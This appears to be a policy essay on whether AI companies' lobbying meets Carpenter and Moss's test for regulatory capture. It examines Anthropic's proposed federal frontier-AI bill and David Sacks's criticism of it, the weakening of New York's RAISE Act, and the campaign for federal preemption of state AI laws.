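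In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, the newspaper columnist Timothy Carney (2026) argues that AI companies don't need to capture anything, because big business is "the father of the regulations" and so has custody of them from the start. He uses "capture" to mean taking over rules that somebody else made. Carpenter and Moss's definition also covers writing statutes, so Carney's complaint would be an ordinary charge of entry-barrier capture if he could show intent and harm.

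Some critics who distrust the AI companies still support regulation. Karpf welcomes it but objects to letting Anthropic's chief executive design it while his company is winning the race. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks President Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### "Capture" as an argument against rules

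Opponents of regulation have their own reasons to talk about capture. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate accusations of capture that seem to serve the accuser's interests. One example is evidence that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave to a House of Lords committee in 2023. That year the firm also announced that it would support political candidates who shared its opposition to "misguided regulatory policy". The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has also warned that efforts to regulate AI risk "carry a big risk of their own: regulatory capture".

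The narrow meaning of "capture" helps AI companies that want weaker rules. If capture means only using rules to create entry barriers, every accusation of capture is an argument against a rule, and a company that gets a rule weakened or scrapped can't be accused of it. Talk of capture can then help bring about corrosive capture. Wei and colleagues cite Adler's *Framing disruption* (2021), which describes how such talk legitimised the deregulation of Boston's ride-for-hire industry.

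The accusation could still be true, since fixed costs burden small firms whether or not the person who says so has invested in them. But an investor's warning about capture deserves as much checking as a large company's warning about safety.

### Amodei and Sacks

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a federal law on frontier AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on using AI to build better AI, and a way to pace development at the frontier. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block training or releases, but he rejects a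 general pause.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council and used to advise the administration on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that the requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Amodei had already written in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that Anthropic's support for regulation gets it accused of regulatory capture.

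Sacks's argument is strongest for audits and embedded evaluators, which a small developer could struggle to pay for. It is weaker for the 60-to-90-day wait, which would slow the companies with the best models, including Anthropic. The wait could still protect a leading company if its competitors had to wait just as long, but exempt competitors would have time to catch up.

VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic also pushed back its release schedule and delayed training its next model by six weeks, without a law requiring it to. This is some evidence that its concern for safety is more than a pretext, although a company about to sell shares may also benefit from looking careful.

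Much of the dispute is over the threshold in a draft bill written by Anthropic, which would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs) as a frontier model. Sacks attacked the bill in October. He conceded that some of its ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In his November reply, he put the leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, 100 times the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

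Raising the threshold to 10²⁷ would answer his objection. But Wei's interviewees gave raising a computing threshold as an example of companies weakening the EU AI Act. Whether the change would remove an entry barrier or corrode a safety rule depends on how dangerous the models between the two thresholds are. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. If the advocates are right, a low threshold could serve the public even though it burdens startups.

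Sacks has shown how Anthropic could gain from its proposals. Stigler might have considered that enough to show capture, but under Carpenter and Moss's definition, Sacks would also need evidence that Anthropic wanted to burden its competitors and a reason to think the public would lose.

### Both charges against one draft

Safety advocates, by contrast, objected that the same Anthropic draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. It would let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A company spokesperson defended the draft as containing "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", but Anthropic agreed to revise it after the advocates' objections, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic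 to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

Both charges could be true, because they concern different provisions. A low computing threshold imposes costs on small developers, while a high bar for blocking releases protects a large developer's models. The draft's text is consistent with either self-interest or good intentions. A self-interested company could want both provisions so that its rivals had to pay for audits and the government could rarely block the company's models. A well-meaning company could want both if it thought that small models were risky and that officials might block useful models on weak evidence.

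Suppose a well-designed law would have benefits of 100 and costs of 40 (the numbers are invented). An overly low threshold brings in harmless models and adds 15 to the costs. An overly high bar for blocking lets some dangerous models through, which removes 30 of the benefits but saves 5 in costs. The total loss is 15 + 30 − 5 = 40, so the law's net benefit falls from 60 to 20. If the company had intended and caused both changes, this would be weak capture in both directions. The law might look moderate overall, but the overly strict threshold would not make up for the weak blocking provision.

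Companies can also take different positions in different settings. Wei and colleagues report that many who supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private, and a congressional staffer told them that trade associations generally lobbied against any rules on general-purpose AI. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Birhane and colleagues had earlier listed Brockman among the backers of a political fund that promotes "industry-friendly policies". He may have changed his mind, or he may favour a few strict limits and few other rules. Finding out what a company wants requires following its position on each provision, including what its trade associations and political funds ask for.

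## Does AI lobbying meet the test for capture?

Carpenter and Moss set three standards for anyone claiming that capture has occurred. First, the claimant must offer a defeasible model of the public interest. Second, they must show that policy shifted away from the public interest and toward the industry. Third, they must show that the industry acted with intent, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused "an appreciable part" of the shift. Someone who meets only one or two of these standards may still have found something, but should be careful about calling it capture.

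If a company would save money under a weaker AI law, capture is plausible but not proven. Carpenter and Moss compare a merely plausible case of capture to a quarrel between a father and son days before the father's murder. The quarrel would interest the police, but it wouldn't be enough to convict the son.

The hardest part of the test is proving that lobbying caused a decision, and Cary Coglianese explains why in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, published in The Regulatory Review. Researchers can observe lobbying, but its influence is the difference between what officials did and what they would have done without it. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2013) complain that generations of researchers have shown little more than a correlation between decisions and an industry's wishes. That correlation could also arise if, for instance, officials were representing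 firms as they represent other constituents.

### How New York's AI safety bill changed

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act places duties on developers of the most advanced models. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored it. Its text changed substantially twice, and industry groups lobbied before each change.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as Gounardes introduced it in March 2025, required annual independent audits and protected employees who reported dangers. A first violation could cost a developer up to 5% of what it had spent on computing to train its frontier models, and later ones up to 15%. On 12 May, eight trade associations and policy groups opposed the bill in a letter to legislative leaders, R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025). They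 objected specifically to the audits and to how the bill calculated fines.

The letter called the audits a barrier to entry for "upstart model developers", though the audits applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing. The letter used the language of entry-barrier capture to argue for a weaker rule.

Open States, which tracks state bills, records amendments on 3 and 9 June and passage on 12 June. By then, the bill no longer included the audits or the employee protections. Fixed maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones had replaced the percentages, which lowered the maximums for any developer that had spent more than $200 million on computing. The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) attributes the loss of the audits and employee protections to later amendments, but neither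 was in the New York State Senate's June text of the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025).

In December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with a near copy of SB 53, California's law on frontier models, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says she reportedly threatened to veto the bill otherwise. The sponsors negotiated, legislative leaders agreed to amend the bill, and on 19 December she signed the text passed in June. The amendments, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), became law in March and take effect on 1 January 2027.

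| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | Governor's proposal, December 2025 | Final amendments, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Dangerous models | No release if it would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | No ban | No ban |
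| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Warning signs before anyone is hurt | Reportable | Mostly not reportable | Mostly not reportable |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Models trained on a larger model's output | Included above $5 million in computing costs | No separate rule | No separate rule |

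Some of the changes matter more than they seem to. Under the June text, a developer had to report the theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, if the theft clearly increased the risk of critical harm. Under the amendments, the developer has to report the theft itself only if it leads to death or bodily injury, when it may be too late for the state to do much.

The revenue threshold removes most duties from young companies that have spent heavily on training but sold little, while leaving them in place for large incumbents. This is the opposite of an entry barrier, but it suits the investors who fund young companies.

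Other amendments made the law stricter. Large developers must now send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law, charge developers for its costs and write further rules, including extra reporting requirements. California gave its agency no similar power. Overall, though, the amendments favored the industry, because they removed the law's ban on dangerous releases and most of its fines.

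### Who asked for the changes

In their public letters, industry groups asked for much more than they got. Writing for the trade association NetChoice, Hedger (2025) argued in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* that the bill would add to a patchwork of state laws, compel speech and punish developers for misuse they couldn't predict. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) also called for a veto. The AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source developers, objected to duties on developers of models derived from frontier models and called the computing threshold arbitrary.

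The final law dropped the separate rule for derived models but kept the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It also removed the condition that training cost more than $100 million, so more models count as frontier models, although the fines apply only to large developers.

Dayen, executive editor of The American Prospect, reports that a representative of Tech:NYC, New York's technology trade group, had told The New York Times that the group wanted the bill to look more like the California law. Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, who had opposed the bill for months, had both recently held fundraisers for Hochul. When she signed the bill, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed its alignment with California.

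Lapowsky, however, reports in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that, according to unnamed sources, Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to California's, and Hochul's proposal went further than the group had asked. If they are right, Hochul was copying California rather than following the group's requests.

Lapowsky also reports that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, had spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York that year. In the week of Governor Hochul's proposal, Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, released an advertisement attacking Bores, who was running for Congress. One source's "gut reaction" was that the fund had scared Hochul. But Bores had raised $250,000 for her campaign at a fundraiser he held, and her spokesperson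 said that donations have no effect on her decisions. Both sides evidently thought she could be persuaded, but we can't tell from the money what persuaded her.

In her approval memorandum, Hochul wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). That objection could explain removing the ban on "unreasonable risk", although making the ban more precise would also have answered it. It doesn't explain cutting the maximum fine for a first violation by 90%. A wish to match California would explain both changes, and a governor could want that without prompting from lobbyists.

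Hochul's later decisions don't settle the question. In October 2026 she signed a law restricting how chatbots behave with children (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). In November she vetoed a bill that would have made AI companies warn users about inaccurate answers. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the legislature had passed the bill almost unanimously and that trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it on constitutional grounds. Hochul gave a similar reason for her veto. She may have deferred to the companies, or she may have found their argument convincing.

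### A verdict on the RAISE Act

The statute is a poor baseline here because the legislature passed the amendments as well as the original. The June text has a similar problem, since the sponsors had already removed provisions that industry groups opposed. A critic would do better to state a separate model. It could say, for example, that no developer should release an AI model that carries an unreasonable risk of a hundred deaths, and that the state should learn of serious warning signs before anyone dies. That model meets the first standard because opponents can argue against it, and did.

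Their best argument is that developers can't foresee every misuse, especially of models that anyone can download and alter. NetChoice compared the bill to blaming a carmaker when a driver speeds. But under the June text, harm done by another person counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable and the developer could reasonably have prevented the harm. Those limits address much of the objection, though open-source developers would still have been unsure what a court would call reasonable.

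On this model, the law shifted away from the public interest and toward the industry's, which meets the second standard. Someone might disagree because they think matching California saves more than the lost provisions were worth, but they would need to explain why fines had to fall so far.

The third standard is met only in part. Industry groups acted, and they plainly intended to weaken or kill the bill. They also plausibly caused some of the shift, most clearly in May and June 2025, when the audits and percentage fines disappeared within a month of a letter objecting to both. But Carpenter and Moss require that firms knowingly pushed policy away from the public interest, and the groups argued in their letters that the bill would harm innovation without making anyone safer. No public document shows that Hochul or the sponsors made a change because a company had asked for it.

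The evidence supports a reasonable suspicion of weak corrosive capture. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes how the sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline, more detailed safety plans and the new office. The public gains less than it would have from the June text, but New York can now enforce these duties itself. The office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). It could use its rulemaking power to restore some of what the law lost, so companies have a strong reason to lobby it.

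### The federal campaign against state laws

Technology companies have also asked the federal government to override state AI laws. The Senate's 2025 budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on such laws, but senators voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Dayen reports that an attempt to add a moratorium to the annual defence bill also failed.

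President Trump then acted without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also denied some federal broadband money to states with AI laws that the administration considers "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflicted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the privacy lawyer Alan Butler as saying that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The administration does need a court to strike down a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit or lost funding can influence a state before a court rules.

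Colorado may be an example. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the Act with a law based mainly on giving people notice. Butler's group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, says the change removed many important safety and testing requirements. This is the clearest case of a state law becoming weaker during the campaign, and at least one company's action is on the public record. But Colorado's elected legislators made the change, and they may have thought the old law unworkable regardless of the lawsuits.

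Carpenter and Moss trust deregulation by elected legislators more than deregulation by agencies, and the preemption campaign partly supports their view. Nearly every senator rejected the moratorium in a public vote, and five months later the administration pursued much the same goal by executive order. Trump is also elected, so his order has some democratic authority, but the trade commissioners, who are appointed, have less.

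The latest attempt in Congress started much closer to what the industry wanted. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden, for three years, state laws on developing AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal duties and fines of up to $1 million a day.

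On 23 July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which applies only to developers training models above 10²⁶ operations. It would have barred states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a summary that replaced this with floor preemption, which would let more protective state laws survive. By 29 November she had not released the full text. The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first, and the next House will have a Democratic majority.

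### The case for one national rule

The industry has its own model of the public interest, in which differing state laws slow the adoption of AI and make everyone poorer. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. He counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced that year and 131 enacted.

Wagener expects about $561 billion of the saving to come from extra tax revenue as companies adopt AI faster. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. If preemption produced only half as much extra revenue, the saving would fall to roughly $320 billion. Even if the estimate were correct, it would measure the effect on the federal budget, not on public welfare, because it leaves out any harm that the state laws prevent.

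The estimate also has little bearing on frontier AI rules, because the state bills it counts cover AI in general, whereas the FRONTIER Act concerns a handful of developers and three kinds of duty. For those developers, New York's amendments have already removed much of the conflict between states. Cooley advises that companies can feasibly comply with the New York and California laws through one harmonised approach, if they watch for a few differences. The patchwork argument is stronger for a small company selling AI products in fifty states than for a developer with more than $500 million in revenue.

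Opponents of preemption want states to remain a backstop for as long as Congress does little. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the June draft would turn the present minimum into a federal maximum and stop states from responding to new harms. The opponents' position is also a defeasible model, because a strong federal law that Congress updated quickly would remove most of the need for a backstop.

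Carpenter and Moss allow repeated majority decisions as one measure of the public interest, and by that measure the Senate's 99–1 vote is some evidence that the moratorium went against it. But the moratorium would have put nothing in place of the state laws, and some of the senators who rejected it might accept preemption in exchange for strict federal duties.

### What the lobbying achieved

The industry has tried hard to influence federal AI legislation. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reports that an industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin in May 2026 for three days of meetings with executives from companies such as Google and Nvidia. The nonprofit's parent, the Information Technology Industry Council, was lobbying for preemption. Obernolte and Trahan released their draft bill four days after the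 aides returned.

The timing looks bad, but the draft was 269 pages long and presumably almost finished before the trip. It included the preemption the council wanted, but it also required audits twice a year, when the council had lobbied for voluntary safety standards. The trip is good evidence of access but weak evidence of influence over the draft.

Election spending is also easier to see than its effects. Dayen reports that Leading the Future promised to spend $100 million on the 2026 midterm elections. Fear of a fund that size could lead legislators to weaken a bill without anyone from the group mentioning the bill to them, and the influence would not appear in the legislative record.

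Written comments to federal agencies seem a less likely route to capture. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Business commenters supplied less evidence than others in comments of the same length, which runs against the theory that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The study did not examine private meetings or how agencies responded to the comments.

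The industry has also lost some important fights. CCIA opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law, at a hearing in March 2026 and asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it in May, but he signed it. Companies and their associations do not all want the same federal law either. The Information Technology Industry Council praised the June draft, but CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in praise of the FRONTIER Act. By November Anthropic's chief executive was calling for mandatory audits and testing. These divisions will make it harder for the industry to dictate what a law says, though it can still block bills.

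The preemption campaign meets the first standard, since both sides have offered models specific enough to dispute. It fails the second at the federal level, because Congress has enacted no preemption and the leading bill has moved away from what the industry wanted. The lobbying easily satisfies the part of the third standard that concerns action and intent, but there is no completed federal shift for it to have caused. The campaign is an attempt at deregulation that has mostly failed so far, so it does not qualify as capture.

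The executive campaign comes closer to meeting the test. If the lawsuits or the threat to broadband money led Colorado to weaken a law that served the public, the campaign would meet the second standard. The third would require evidence that companies had helped bring about the federal pressure or that xAI's own suit had changed legislators' minds. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, have the investigative tools to trace industry influence, though he worries that they are too busy.

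Floor preemption could also shift some lobbying away from Congress. An official or court would have to decide which state laws are more protective than the federal one, and a company that couldn't persuade Congress to override a state law could try to persuade that official or court instead.
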